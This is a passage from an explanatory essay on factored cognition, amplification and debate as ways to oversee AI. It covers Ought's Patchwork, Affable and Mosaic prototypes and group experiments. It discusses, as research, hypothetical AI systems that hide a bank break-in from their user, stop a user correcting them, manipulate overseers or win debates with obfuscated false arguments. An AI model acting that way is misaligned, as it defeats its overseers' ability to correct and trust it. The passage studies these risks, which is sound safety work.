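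The written record offers some further protection. Everything that influenced a step was on the worker's screen, so a second person can repeat the step from the same screen, and a disagreement between them identifies a step to check. Reflection also lets workers inspect the whole tree.

### Small errors add up

Small steps are easy to get right, but a tree has many of them. If each of 100 steps has a 1% chance of failure, all of them succeed only about 37% of the time (0.99<sup>100</sup>).

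Ensembling, which means giving the same small task to several people and combining their answers, can make the tree much more reliable. When five people do each step and the majority decides, a step goes wrong only if at least three of them fail. If each person fails 1% of the time, that happens about once in 100,000 steps, so the whole tree is right about 99.9% of the time.

| Each worker's failure rate | One worker per step | Majority of 5 | Majority of 21 |
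|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 37% | 99.9% | Over 99.99% |
| 5% | 0.6% | 89% | Over 99.99% |
| 10% | 0.003% | 42% | 99.99% |
| 20% | Practically 0 | 0.3% | 91% |

The table gives the chance that all 100 steps are right. A few voters per step can make a tree of easy steps reliable, but they help little when the steps are hard. At a 20% failure rate, a majority of five still gets one step in 17 wrong, and the tree almost never succeeds. Using 21 people per step raises the chance of success to 91%, but requires 2,100 workers. If most people would give the same wrong answer to a step, adding voters makes that answer more likely to win. How often real judges disagree therefore matters a great deal, and later experiments measured it.

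These figures assume that workers fail independently. Suppose one question in a thousand is so misleading that everybody gets it wrong. The chance of meeting no such question in 100 steps is about 90%, and no number of voters can raise the tree's success rate above that. If every mistake is shared, five votes are no better than one, and the success rate of the tree with a 1% failure rate per step falls back to 37%. Copies of a language model have the same training and so tend to make the same mistakes, which limits how much voting over model calls can help.

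Voting also requires answers that can match, as they should when five people multiply 3 by 5019. Five people who plan a bus network will produce five different plans. Christiano attempts to extend voting to such cases with reliability amplification. Three workers discuss the task and each proposes an answer. Each then approves the proposals she finds acceptable, and the system picks at random from those with the most approvals.

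If each of three workers has a 1% chance of behaving badly, two or more will do so only about 0.03% of the time, but exactly one will do so nearly 3% of the time. Picking a proposal at random would then choose the bad one a third of the time, which puts the failure rate back at about 1%. The scheme therefore helps only if the two good workers can recognise each other's proposals as good more often than chance. Christiano gives an example where they can't. There are 99 good answers and one bad one, and people who hold different good answers have no way to agree, so no vote can bring the failure rate below 1%.

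The method can also fail when one bad worker is much cleverer than her colleagues, because she may tilt the vote in ways they don't notice. On a long task, three workers may each have a different plan. If the group adopts one and its author fails, the others can't take over unless they have worked out a shared version of the plan.

Arguing about proposals also takes time away from the task, so greater reliability costs some ability. Say that a round of adding helpers raises ability by Δ′ and multiplies the failure rate by R′, while a round of voting divides the failure rate by R and lowers ability by Δ. Alternating between the two makes progress only if

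Δ′ / log R′ > Δ / log R.

Christiano thought this quite plausible but not certain. If it's false, each round of amplification produces a more capable system that fails more often.

### Knowledge that doesn't come apart

A tree of limited people may be unable to work out certain ideas even if none of them makes a careless mistake. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the risks of advanced AI, argued this in *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal* (2018). He imagines workers who live for one day, start out knowing only arithmetic, and are clever enough to understand algebra by the evening. He asks how a group of them could invent Hessian-free optimisation, a way of training neural networks that relies on second derivatives. A layperson can understand a second derivative as acceleration, but Yudkowsky knows of no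 everyday comparison that would explain Hessian-free optimisation well enough for someone to use it in a design.

Pointers and a universal Turing machine would let the workers run a program that invents Hessian-free optimisation. Yudkowsky accepts this, but says it ruins the argument for trust. He compares the tree to the philosopher John Searle's Chinese Room, in which a man who knows no Chinese follows written rules for handling symbols and so produces fluent replies. The man can't use the room to order the food he likes, because he doesn't know which symbols are about food. In the same way, well-meaning workers can't steer a plan that none of them understands. They may intend to stop any harmful use of the method, but they would not recognise one.

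In 2016, Christiano posed a similar puzzle in which workers who have never studied calculus must write a good textbook on general relativity, with one day each. None of them can learn the theory in a day, so the understanding has to be spread across many people, who must still write correct sentences about it. He said this sounded like a hard problem.

In his reply to Yudkowsky, he agrees that the difficulties are legitimate and that amplification can't do better than letting a person think for as long as she likes. But he expects that even people with little time each would eventually reach good enough answers, and he thinks a tree could do things that seem to him harder than inventing Hessian-free optimisation. Since they disagree about how far thinking can be split up, he proposes finding simple tasks on which their predictions differ and running the experiment.

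Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher who wrote a newsletter on the field, thought Ought had chosen tasks where success would support an argument for safety but failure wouldn't show that the approach was hopeless. He didn't expect a small number of people to solve the hardest exercises in a textbook they hadn't read, at least without additional tricks, and he doubted that Ought expected it either. From early on, Ought had discussed ways to get larger trees, for instance by automating some of the splitting or by caching, which means storing a worker's action and reusing it when the same context comes up again. Shah's point is fair for small trials, but it also makes the hypothesis hard to refute, because a defender can always say that the tree was too small.

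The cryptographer Wei Dai raised a different problem, about knowledge that a person has but can't explain. Someone who has learned French from thousands of examples can translate a sentence when she sees it whole. She can't say how she does it, so she can't break the task into steps for workers who each see one word.

Christiano gives a mathematical version of this. Suppose that a person's brain contains a random function *f*, which takes a string of bits and returns a single bit. The only way to learn *f* of a string is to read her the string, one bit per second. If each worker has *N* seconds, the group can find *f* for any string of up to *N* bits but for no longer string, however many workers it has, because the values of *f* for shorter strings give no information about its values for longer ones. This limit is harmless if *f* is noise, but if *f* holds knowledge about how to predict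 events, a system with that knowledge may outcompete one without it.

In *Universality and security amplification*, Christiano proposes to keep splitting tasks even though, after enough rounds, the group may know no French and be able to suggest only that someone consult a dictionary. He calls the result an "impoverished overseer", a worker who can respond only to the billion most common questions. The key question for him, which he doesn't claim to answer, is whether enough copies of this worker could still become arbitrarily capable by drawing on outside sources, including human experts.

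Dai replied that the same loss would affect the qualities that are supposed to make the tree safe. People also can't fully explain how they understand a request or judge what would help the person who made it. Workers who see only fragments would take requests too literally and miss ambiguities. They could try to learn these skills from outside experts, but they would face the same trade-off as before. Long conversations could expose the expert to manipulation, while short ones would leave out most of what she knows.

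Christiano responded by requiring only that the tree be corrigible, meaning that it never resists correction. Dai's example was an AI that is told to make money and secretly breaks into a bank, unaware that its user would think this wrong. Christiano counts that as incompetence, and expects even a moderately competent system to avoid it. He would call the system incorrigible if it hid the break-in because it knew that its user would object. A corrigible system that makes mistakes might improve over time, but it still has to recognise a correction when it receives one, which again takes some of the understanding of language that Dai expects the tree to lose.

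### Bad inputs and sensible steps

Ensembling gives no protection against a message that corrupts everyone who reads it. If a clever argument would persuade one copy of Christiano to sabotage the group's work, it would persuade all ten copies in a group of ten. He calls such a message an attack, and he uses the term "security amplification" for the search for groups that are harder to attack than their members.

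The aim is that no worker reads anything complicated enough to be an attack. In meta-execution, workers see even the question only in pieces, through pointers. If the simplest attack on one person is more complicated than the simplest questions the group has to ask, the group can break every dangerous message into harmless parts. A group made of such groups should be even harder to attack, and repeating this step should eventually leave no feasible message that works.

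This needs a measure of how complicated a question is. Christiano imagines producing questions at random in many ways. Half of the time, the method is to take another random question and pick one of the subquestions that come up in answering it. If µ(*Q*) is the probability of producing question *Q*, its complexity is

*k*(*Q*) = −log µ(*Q*).

A question that rarely comes up is therefore complex. Now take a subquestion *Q*′ that could have come from any of several parent questions *Q*<sub>i</sub>, each with *N* subquestions. Its probability is at least

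µ(*Q*′) ≥ Σ µ(*Q*<sub>i</sub>) / 2*N*.

For example, "When did it happen?" might come from asking whether an event caused the Great Depression or resulted from the Spanish flu. The subquestion is simpler than its parent as long as that parent accounts for less than 1/(2*N*) of the total, where *N* is the number of subquestions. With 16 subquestions, the fraction is 1/32, so each must leave out about five bits of information about where it came from. Isolating workers therefore makes them harder to attack as well as keeping a clean record, because a worker who could guess the original question would be easier to attack through it.

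Christiano also estimates how simple an attack might be. Someone who writes a random question every 30 seconds during working hours produces about 200,000 a year. He thinks ten people, with some deliberate searching, could easily test whether 100 million random questions contain an attack. He would feel fairly safe relying on a careful, well-briefed worker for 10<sup>8</sup> questions and unsafe at 10<sup>30</sup>, but he doesn't know where between those numbers attacks would begin to appear. He says his measure of complexity can't be the right one. In a later note on security amplification, he wrote that meta-execution alone can't work, although he still found the general approach plausible.

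The argument also has a gap, because protecting the workers individually doesn't protect the computation they carry out together. A group that can run any program can run an attacker's program while each worker sees only a harmless step.

The system can also become dangerous without an attacker. One worker asks, "What does the user want?" and gets a description of the user's values. Another asks, "What behaviour is best according to those values?" Both questions seem reasonable, but the second treats the description as the goal. If the description is slightly wrong, the user will try to correct the system, and the best plan for achieving the written goal may include stopping her. Christiano prefers to ask what to do given that the description is the group's best guess about the user's values. The next worker then knows that the guess may be wrong and that checking with the user is worthwhile.

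Few people would notice the difference between these questions without training, and Christiano admits that workers need to know which kinds of optimisation cause trouble as well as being sensible. He expects this to go well mainly because he expects theoretical progress on the question. Yudkowsky describes a worse case, in which the tree searches powerfully for whatever wins its own workers' approval. He would expect that search to find ways of manipulating them, and Christiano agrees that the project would then face the same problem it started with. Security amplification is thus a research programme with a plausible first step, but it doesn't yet give assurance about any tree that someone could build.

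### A flaw that nobody can find

In the multiplication example, the honest expert beat the dishonest one because he knew which part was wrong. Researchers call this kind of contest a debate. Elizabeth Barnes and Christiano tested debate with people arguing over physics questions and found that a dishonest debater can often avoid being caught this way.

*Debate update* (2020) describes a problem it calls obfuscated arguments. The dishonest debater builds a long argument with very few flawed steps and doesn't know where the flaws are. The honest debater knows that the conclusion is false but can't find the flaws either, and can only tell the judge that every step has a small chance of being wrong. A dishonest debater would say the same about a long argument that was correct.

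Barnes and Christiano's simplest illustration uses RSA-2048, a number of 617 digits. Tests show that it isn't prime, but nobody has published its factors. The honest debater says that it has factors and offers a proof that the test is reliable. The dishonest debater picks a number X and claims that there is no factor below X and none above it. At least one of these two claims must be false, but a debater who could reliably tell which would be able to factor the number. Barnes and Christiano don't think this trick would fool a good judge, because the honest debater could explain that checking the proof is much easier than factoring.

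A general method for defending a false claim F is harder to guard against. The arguer chooses a statement A that is about 50% likely to be true, then argues that A is true and that A implies F. The second claim is false if A is true, and the first is false if A is false. Each claim can be split again the same way, and exactly one statement at the bottom will always be false. After ten rounds there are 1,024 statements. A judge who checks 100 at random will miss the false one about 90% of the time.

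Barnes and Christiano believed they could build such arguments for all the physics questions they had studied. Honest arguments looked similar. Two honest trees already had around 30 nodes each with less than half of the argument written out. In the largest disagreement at the bottom of the trees, one side gave a statement a probability of about 100% and the other gave it 96%. The judge often had to be at least 99% sure of a statement to side with the honest debater, which is probably too much to expect of a judge.

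They conclude that a judge can trust a large argument only if it is small enough to search for a single flaw, or if it would take many flaws to make it fail. The same problem affects trees without debaters, where the equivalent of an obfuscated argument is a decomposition that includes questions the model can't answer. Such a tree may give the wrong answer but look just like a sound one until somebody unpacks the whole tree.

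Debaters could avoid this by writing out everything for the judge. But *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* (2024) points out that a computation that is short for an AI may become impossibly long when broken into steps a person can judge. Debate explores only one path through the tree to avoid that length.

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, respond by changing the second debater's job. The prover, Alice, breaks a claim into subclaims. The estimator, Bob, gives each subclaim a probability instead of having to find the false one. Alice then picks a subclaim and says whether Bob's probability is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that subclaim. In the RSA-2048 case, Bob could give both of Alice's claims a probability of 50%. Alice would need to know which probability was wrong to win, and she doesn't.

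They prove that if Alice is dishonest, Bob can win on average with about as much computation as she uses, even when neither of them can find the flaw. They also prove that an honest Alice can win against any Bob, provided that she can solve her subproblems and her argument is stable. An argument is stable if small changes in the probabilities of its subclaims don't have a large effect on whether the main claim is true.

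Many correct arguments fail this condition. For example, a proof might have 100 steps that must all be right. Bob can reasonably give each step a 99% chance of being correct, and if the steps are independent, the whole proof has only a 37% chance. Alice can't show that he is far wrong about any one step, so the protocol rejects her proof, as it would reject a false proof with the same structure.

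In code review, an honest Alice could meet the condition by supplying many tests. Bob might doubt each one, but together they would make it likely that the code works. More generally, a claim supported by enough independent pieces of evidence has a stable argument, for much the same reason that a majority vote of five protects a tree from one careless worker.

The proofs also assume that human answers to the simplest questions are right, and that Bob knows roughly what Alice knows. The guarantee may not hold if people have a consistent bias or if Alice is a much stronger model than Bob. The July 2026 version of the paper corrects an error in the main theorem, which was caused by how an earlier version defined stability. The protocol protects against false arguments, but it doesn't solve Barnes and Christiano's problem of telling a correct long argument from an obfuscated one, because it rejects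 both if they are fragile. No one knows how many important questions have stable arguments.

### When the pieces are as hard to judge as the whole

Independent evidence may be scarce in the work that AI safety researchers most want to supervise. In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) consider a plan to let AI systems do more and more of the research on making their successors safe. The research would end with an estimate of the probability that the next system is scheming, meaning that it strategically pursues a hidden goal. The paper argues that this estimate could be badly wrong even if the AI systems doing the research aren't trying to deceive anyone.

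Much of this research has no clear standard of success, and people's judgement of it is systematically flawed. Splitting the work up may only move the difficulty into the subquestions. For example, one subquestion might be how relevant an experiment is when it was run on a small model deliberately trained to misbehave. Experts may disagree about that as much as they do about the whole question. Training a system on human approval makes the problem worse, because it removes the mistakes that reviewers catch and leaves the ones they miss.

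Combining the answers is also difficult. Suppose that ten papers each halve the odds that a system is scheming, starting from even odds. If the papers are independent, the probability falls below 0.1%. If all ten rest on the same assumption about how models behave, they may provide little more evidence than one paper, which would leave the probability near 33%. The overall estimate could therefore be off by a factor of more than 300 even if each paper is correct on its own. A worker who sees one paper can't detect the shared assumption, and the worker at the root sees ten favourable answers. Bowkis and colleagues say that existing methods, including debate and amplification, can't satisfactorily handle such connections.

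They think decomposition still helps if each piece is easier to judge than the whole, but they consider it an open question how often this is true of safety research. One way to find out is to take problems that experts can judge and other people can't, and measure how much closer the other people get to the experts' answers when the problems are broken into pieces.

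## What the command-line prototypes showed

An experiment of that kind needs software to give each person a workspace, collect their answer and pass it to whoever asked. Christiano wrote one such program, dwimmer, and Ought produced two more in 2018, Patchwork and Affable. All three run from a command line, where the user types instructions and reads text. Ought ran its group experiments in other software, so what these programs provide is closer to case reports than to experimental results. But anyone writing a working program has to settle details that a design on paper can leave vague, such as when two questions count as the same and what happens if an answer never arrives.

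### dwimmer: teaching by answering

In Christiano's *dwimmer*, the user can enter a command to `ask` a question, `view` a piece of data, or `reply` to whoever asked. A new copy of the program can answer almost nothing, because all the rules for answering questions are stored in a database that starts out empty. The user fills the database by using the program. When she chooses a command for a situation, it becomes the rule for that situation.

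Mistakes are more serious in dwimmer than in a conversation, because a bad command stays in the database. The program therefore gives the user two ways to undo them. With `replace`, the user substitutes new text for an earlier output, and the program removes everything that came after it. With `correct`, the user deletes the rule that produced an entry and types a new command to use instead. This is much like debugging a program made up of a person's earlier decisions.

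Each answer also comes with a channel for follow-up questions, which works like Ought's labels @1, @2 and @3. If the channel is `y`, the user can type `ask@y how reliable is that answer?` and get a response and a new channel. Old conversations pile up, which is partly why Christiano included a `delete` command for closing channels that users no longer needed. He called dwimmer a rough prototype and warned that he would probably discard other people's contributions to it.

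### How Patchwork works

*Patchwork* is a test bed for HCH that Ben Weinstein-Raun wrote in Python. Ought released it in May 2018 as a model for a later multi-user web app.

The user sees one context at a time. It shows the question, a scratchpad for notes, the subquestions so far, and a pointer to the workspace before its latest change. The question, the scratchpad and the text of the subquestions are unlocked from the start, but the answers are locked. A locked pointer appears only as a label, such as `$a1` for the answer to the first subquestion or `$w1` for the workspace that produced that answer. An unlocked pointer appears with its contents, as in `[$1: Hello, world]`.

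H can take four actions: `ask` a subquestion, use `scratch` to replace her notes, `unlock` a pointer, or `reply`. Each action creates a new context rather than changing the one in front of her. Asking a subquestion creates two. One is the successor to H's own context, which now lists the subquestion, and the other is the first context of a new workspace, where somebody will answer the subquestion.

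The program's scheduler decides when to carry out each action and which context to show to which user. It also records every context that a user has dealt with and the action she chose. If the same context comes up again, the scheduler repeats the action without asking anyone. Ought described this caching as the first step towards automating H.

For caching to work, the program must detect when two contexts are the same. Patchwork keeps all its data in one store that merges duplicates. If two workers in distant branches both write "What is 3 * 5019?", the second gets the address of the text that the first one stored. An answer that isn't ready yet has a placeholder, and if the answer later matches something already in the store, the program redirects the placeholder there. Two pieces of text count as equal if they look the same when printed, so "What is three times 5019?" is a different question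 and a worker has to answer it separately.

Patchwork also uses lazy evaluation, which delays work until someone needs the result. H can pass on `$a1` before anyone has answered the first subquestion. She can ask three questions in a row, putting the first answer into the second question and the second answer into the third, without waiting. The program puts her successor context on hold only when she unlocks the third answer, and only until that answer is ready. Ought hoped that laziness would reduce human work, because people would do a subtask only in as much detail as the person using the result required. If H requests a list of every bus route in a city and then opens only the first entry, nobody needs to write out the others.

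### Counting one list to count them all

Ought shows what caching can achieve with the example of finding a list's length. H receives the question "What is the length of list `$1`?", where `$1` points to a linked list, and she never unlocks the pointer.

| What H sees below the question | What H does |
|---|---|
| Nothing | Asks "Is `$1` empty?" |
| That subquestion, with its answer locked | Unlocks `$a1` |
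| The answer "No" | Asks "What is the remainder of list `$1`?" |
| The same, plus a locked `$a2` | Asks "What is the length of list `$a2`?" |
| The same, plus a locked `$a3` | Asks "What is 1 + `$a3`?" |
| The same, plus a locked `$a4` | Replies with `$a4` |
| The answer "Yes" in place of "No" | Replies with 0 |

The fourth action is to ask for the length of a shorter list. A worker answering that question would see exactly what H saw at the start, so the program reuses the action already recorded for that context instead of consulting a person. It asks whether the shorter list is empty, then repeats the process with even shorter lists. It consults a person only when it reaches the empty list and the answer is "Yes" for the first time. Two completed workspaces, one for a non-empty list and one for an empty list, are therefore enough to teach the program the method.

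If every pointer opens directly onto its value, a list of three items takes 41 actions without caching. With caching, people choose 16 actions, the seven in the table and nine more for the small questions about emptiness, remainders and sums. A list of five items would take 65 actions without caching, but once the actions for the three-item list are cached, people need to supply only two, the answers to 1 + 3 and 1 + 4.

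As those two sums show, the program has a recorded method for counting but only separate facts for addition, so counting a list of 1,000 items would require almost a thousand new facts. Workers could avoid this by storing numbers as lists of digits and recording the rules for adding one digit and carrying. However, they would have to think of this without a prompt from the program.

Caching works here because H doesn't look at the items. If she opened the first one and saw "a", her later actions would apply only to lists that begin with "a". Decisions are most reusable when people make them with the least information. That suits counting, but a worker who has to judge whether an argument is convincing must read it, and once she has unlocked the text, her context will hardly ever come up again. Leaving pointers closed fills the cache with useful entries, but it also lets a worker pass along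 something she should have checked.

### When H doesn't act alike twice

Patchwork assumes that H is a pure function, meaning the same context always leads to the same action. In its May 2018 talk, Ought also pretended that all the humans in the system were essentially identical, though it acknowledged this was obviously false.

Because the program caches replies, the first person to see a context decides the reply for everyone, even if others would have answered differently. Suppose the first worker asked for the length of an empty list mistakenly replies 1 instead of 0. From then on, the program gives every list a length that is one too high, and never shows the faulty context to anyone else who might object. Without caching, the same mistake would have affected only one answer.

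Caching also undermines ensembling. If the program stores the first person's action and repeats it four times, the majority of five reflects only one person's choice. A system that uses both methods would have to gather the votes first and store only the result, so it would need five people in every new context.

Some answers also depend on things that aren't on the screen. "What is the temperature in Ottawa?" has different right answers in January and July, but a cache would keep returning the old one. A worker who sees a problem for the second time might sensibly try another approach, but the program is built on the assumption that she wouldn't. None of Patchwork's four actions corresponds to dwimmer's `correct`, so H can't withdraw a recorded decision from inside a session.

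A less rigid system would predict what H would do in contexts that are merely similar to earlier ones. Ought warned that such a system must know when to abstain, because even a small rate of wrong predictions could lead to sequences of inappropriate actions. It studied this problem separately in a project called Predicting Slow Judgments. Participants judged how likely statements about politics and rough numerical estimates were to be true, then judged them again with more time to think. The researchers tried to predict the slow judgements mostly from the fast ones. Ought reported that two team members who made the predictions by hand did about as well as simple statistical models, which suggests that the data contained few patterns. One researcher spent about 400 hours on the project, for relatively little scientific gain.

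Even good predictions may not save enough work when a task takes an exponentially large number of actions. Automating 90% of the answers in the quadrillion-question computation described earlier would still leave people 100 trillion questions to answer. Ought concluded that such tasks require automating entire subtrees, which distillation is meant to do.

### What Patchwork lacked

Ought published Patchwork's code with a list of its shortcomings, and said that Patchwork's abstractions were probably not powerful enough for a complete HCH system. Most of the problems come from features that work well separately but interfere with each other.

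Patchwork has no budgets, so caching could cause infinite loops. Suppose that H answers a question by asking the same question again. A human helper would eventually get tired of this, but an automated system can repeat the recorded action forever. Patchwork includes a check to stop these loops. Budgets would make the check unnecessary because they shrink with every subquestion.

But budgets also make caching less useful. H's budget is part of what she sees, so the same question with 900 calls left and with 1,100 calls left is two different contexts, and an action recorded for one doesn't apply to the other. Ought considered three remedies:

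- The program could round budgets to the nearest power of ten, as Christiano had done in some of his own programs. Budgets of up to a million calls would then produce only seven different contexts, although H would know what she could spend only roughly.
- It could hide the budget behind a pointer, so that H sees the number only if she asks about it.
- It could replace exact matching with prediction and treat contexts as equal when they are similar enough, which brings back the problem of knowing when to abstain.

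Lazy evaluation causes trouble when a subquestion has no answer. H may have passed `$a1` to someone else before the helper finds that the question makes no sense or that the budget has run out. Patchwork had no way to mark an answer as failed, so another worker could be asked "What is 7 * [I can't answer that question]?"

One solution would be to prepare two possible successors for every subquestion, one for success and one for failure. The program would continue with the likelier one. If that turned out to be wrong, it would go back, start the other and discard any work that depended on the mistake. This is a form of speculative execution, which computer processors use when they guess which way a program will branch. Ought thought the technique could go further. If answers to some question usually have the form "The answer is #1", the program could assume that form and let H continue before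 the answer exists. It could even guess the value behind a pointer. The more the program guesses, the closer it comes to a trained model that predicts the whole answer, and Ought wanted to know whether the same technology could handle both speculative execution and this kind of prediction.

Reflection was incomplete too. A worker could pass around and inspect a tree of workspaces, and because each workspace links to its predecessor, she could infer many of the actions that produced it. But she couldn't tell which pointers people had unlocked. This is a serious omission if the record is to be used for supervision, because a worker who called an argument sound after reading every step would look the same as one who had never opened it. Ought suggested making the whole history of contexts available through a pointer.

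The list also covers corrections to subquestions. If H realises after a large computation that she should have worded a subquestion differently, she can't edit it, because nothing in the store ever changes. She can ask the new question with a pointer to the old computation, which the new helpers can search for work to reuse. Ought wasn't sure that this would be as convenient as real edits, and was willing to reconsider whether to allow them. Finally, support for several users was makeshift. For example, Ought hadn't decided what should happen when two people enter the same root question.

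### Affable and the lambda calculus

In late 2018, Ought replaced Patchwork with Affable, which Derek Elkins wrote in Haskell, a programming language built around functions. Its user interface is similar to Patchwork's. Underneath, Affable is an interpreter for a simple programming language, and users supply the program a piece at a time, whenever the interpreter reaches a situation it has no instructions for. Affable can export the recorded actions as fairly readable Haskell code. For example, the table of actions for finding the length of a list would become a short function with one case for an empty list and another for any other list.

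Affable keeps all its state in a standard SQL database, which other programs can search. Ought expected this to help with finding faults, handling more data and moving to a web app later. Ought also expected it to support reflection and distillation, since both need access to a record of what people did.

Elkins then tested whether a finite number of human actions could automate any computation. He used the lambda calculus, a minimal programming language in which everything is a function and the only operation is to apply one function to another, yet which can express any computation. He answered questions of the form "What does [expression] evaluate to?" by following the rules of a simple abstract machine for evaluating such expressions. He did this for two expressions:

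(λx.x)(λy.y)

(λx.λy.x)(λw.w)(λz.z)

In the first expression, λx.x returns whatever it is given. Its input is λy.y, the same function with the variable renamed, so the result is λy.y. The second expression begins with a function that takes two inputs and returns the first, so the result is its first input, λw.w.

Ought reported that after these two examples, Affable could evaluate every later expression without human help. These included one that raises a number to a power, with the numbers written as functions, and others that loop forever. Elkins read the recorded behaviour as code and confirmed that it was correct.

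Two examples are enough because the machine has very few rules, which cover variables, functions and applying functions. It also keeps a list of the variables' current values. In the first expression, the value of x is at the top of this list. In the second, the machine has to skip the value of y to find x. Once someone has recorded both cases, with the rest of the list behind a locked pointer, the program can search a list of any length. The counting example showed the same effect, but here there are no separate sums left to learn, because the numbers are also functions.

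In the test, a person demonstrated at a keyboard that such systems are computationally universal, which had previously only been argued on paper. The test also showed that someone can inspect an automated system of this kind by reading its rules, which is much harder with a neural network. It is unclear how far that benefit extends, because a person can check a few rules for evaluating expressions, but a cache built from open-ended questions could contain millions of entries, each specific to one text.

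The test is very weak evidence about people's ability to split up questions, because Elkins already knew the algorithm and entered it through an unusual interface. He had the whole method in his head while he answered, so the workers were only nominally isolated. The same is true when anyone uses these programs alone. She plays every H in turn, remembers the root question when she answers a subquestion about it, and can rely on things she never wrote down. The infinite loops also count only partly in the system's favour. They show that the automation follows its rules faithfully, but without budgets it will also follow a bad decomposition forever.

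Elkins's test doesn't determine who works next when many people and many workspaces are waiting. Ought thought the most natural choice in the long run would be to let the system decide by answering questions such as "Which workspace should we show next to user #312?" People would then have to reason about the system's own work, a skill Ought expected to be critical to factored cognition. But answering such a question takes workspaces too, and these also have to wait for someone, so at some point the system needs a simpler rule.

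Ought planned to combine reflection, laziness, distillation, speculative execution and this kind of scheduling in one prototype. The tools it released in September 2022 instead used language models as the workers. Ought describes its Interactive Composition Explorer as a Python library for writing and debugging programs that combine calls to language models, and as a way to see a trace of what such a program did.

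### A web app built too soon

While Weinstein-Raun was working on Patchwork, Ozzie Gooen and Andrew Schreiber built Mosaic, a web app in which users could create and edit question trees with pointers. The first version had no automation and didn't schedule work between users. After building Patchwork, Ought thought that perhaps it should have worked out the concepts in a command-line program before starting Mosaic. It expected to rewrite large parts of the app once it understood the foundations better, and decided to do more conceptual work, perhaps using throwaway code, before writing software.

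The difficulties with Patchwork support this view. How a system stores its data depends on whether budgets are visible, whether pointers can lead to unfinished answers, and whether a record includes what people opened, and these choices are hard to change later. A command-line program lets developers find such conflicts before anyone has designed a screen.

But Ought also believed that it should already have run basic experiments with several users. So far it had tried factored cognition only informally, with one person at a time using Mosaic. It still wanted to delay extensive experiments until it had a web app with caching, but basic ones didn't need Patchwork, since a human manager could hand out the work. Ought planned to try this with about five participants within two months, to find out how much harder decomposition becomes when the workers are actually isolated from one another.

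## Experiments in which groups answered questions piece by piece

Ought soon gave up its plan to have a human manager assign the work in Mosaic. The job was harder than Ought had expected, probably because workspaces had to be assigned so quickly. At the pace of Ought's later sessions, with eight people taking 90-second turns, someone needs a new workspace about every 11 seconds, and the manager has to know each time which workspaces are free and which are still waiting for answers. Zak Miller, a web developer, built a scheduler to assign the work automatically, and Ought began its group experiments.

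In the second half of 2018, Ought ran about 100 participant-hours of experiments. Half of them used Mosaic and half used Relay, a simpler web app in which people take turns on a single shared page. Unlike Patchwork and Affable, neither app could reuse recorded actions, so people had to do every step themselves.

### What Mosaic needed for several users

Mosaic's scheduler never gives the same workspace to two people at once. It spreads work evenly over the root questions and sends people to subquestions before the questions that depend on them, so that workers don't open a workspace before any answers have come back. Deep trees are still slow because some turns must happen one after another. In a tree with five levels, someone must ask a subquestion at each of the top four levels, someone must answer at the bottom, and then four people must reply in turn on the way up. At 90 seconds each,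 these nine turns take 13.5 minutes however many people are available, and follow-up questions add more.

Miller also added budgets, which Mosaic counts in working time instead of calls. Mosaic can instead limit the number of characters that enter and leave a workspace. It also began turning any text in square brackets into a pointer automatically, which made pointers easier to use.

Finally, Ought introduced oracles, users with unlimited budgets and full background information. Researchers learn little from watching a group split up subquestions that can clearly be solved that way. An oracle answers these directly and leaves the more interesting ones to the ordinary participants. For instance, if a worker asks which paragraph of a passage mentions a storm, an oracle can tell her.

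Oracles save a lot of labour, but a group that gets the right answer with an oracle's help has solved the problem only on the assumption that it could have done the oracle's part too. An oracle who knows the whole passage may think a subquestion is trivial when people who see only fragments would have got it wrong. She may also put more into her answer than the question asked for, because she knows how the answer will be used.

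### Seven sessions on reading questions

Ought held seven one-hour sessions online over two months, each with 7 to 10 participants from OpenAI, MIRI and similar organisations. The sessions totalled about 50 participant-hours, including time for discussing strategy and giving feedback. Stuhlmüller, Ought's chief executive, confirmed in an online discussion that the participants up to then knew the research background, including what amplification is and what problem it is meant to solve. Few groups of strangers would be as able, or as patient with an awkward tool.

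In all but one session, the groups answered multiple-choice questions about reading passages from the SAT, an American university admissions test. All but the most recent session had a time limit, generally 90 seconds per workspace. At 250 words a minute, a person can read 375 words in that time, and the passages were usually longer than 500. Nobody could read the whole passage and answer the question in one turn. If the question was why an author mentions a storm, a group might instead ask one worker where the storm appears, another what the surrounding paragraph argues, and others whether each possible answer fits.

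Ought estimated that questions one person can answer in 5 to 10 minutes take a group at least 1 to 2 hours to answer piece by piece. The sessions ended after an hour, and the groups finished only a few of the questions they attempted. Ought thought they could have solved many or all of them with more time.

The estimate implies an overhead of about twelve times if it refers to total labour, or nearer a hundred times if it refers to elapsed time with eight people working throughout. The second session fits the lower figure better. With 7 to 10 people working for an hour on five root questions, each question could receive at most 1.4 to 2 hours of labour, and less once they had stopped to talk. Even on the lower estimate, most of those trees would have run out of time. An unfinished tree has no answer to mark, so the sessions provide very little evidence of how accurate such groups are.

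The isolation was also weaker than in the theory. None of the scheduling rules Ought described stopped a person from returning to a tree she had already seen. Someone who worked in 90-second turns for the full hour would have had 40 turns, or about eight on each of the second session's five trees. By her eighth turn on a tree, she could know the passage quite well and use that knowledge without writing it down.

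### What the participants changed

At first, Ought asked participants in its internal trials to hold back, for example by not using all their time or not opening too many pointers. It later dropped these requests and let participants do whatever the software allowed. This made the task simpler and the results easier to interpret, because when people hold back, nobody can tell whether a failure came from the limits of the system or from too much restraint.

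The groups still needed rules of their own. They hadn't resolved whether a worker should try to use all the time her part of the tree had received or return what she couldn't use well. Returning time helps the others only if they expect it and can use it. Participants kept a document of strategies and proposed norms, but by the end of the seven sessions they hadn't settled on a set that everyone accepted and followed. Ought concluded that it needed mostly the same people each week, so that they could become good at splitting questions.

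Ought changed its mind most clearly about the time limit. The 90-second limit forced people to split the work, but it also made them frantic, and Ought came to think that this might make the problem harder than necessary. A worker who is rushing may ask a vague subquestion and waste several other people's turns. Ought became more optimistic about limiting each workspace to, say, 400 characters of input and output. That is roughly 70 words, so a worker still can't take in a whole passage, but she can think calmly about the part she sees.

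This preference came from experience in the sessions, and Ought hadn't compared the two limits on the same questions. Character limits also don't restrict thinking that participants don't write down. That may be acceptable in an exploratory experiment, since the aim was to see whether people could split the questions at all. It is a bigger problem when the goal is to produce a complete record for training a model.

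### Relay: ten minutes each on the same puzzle

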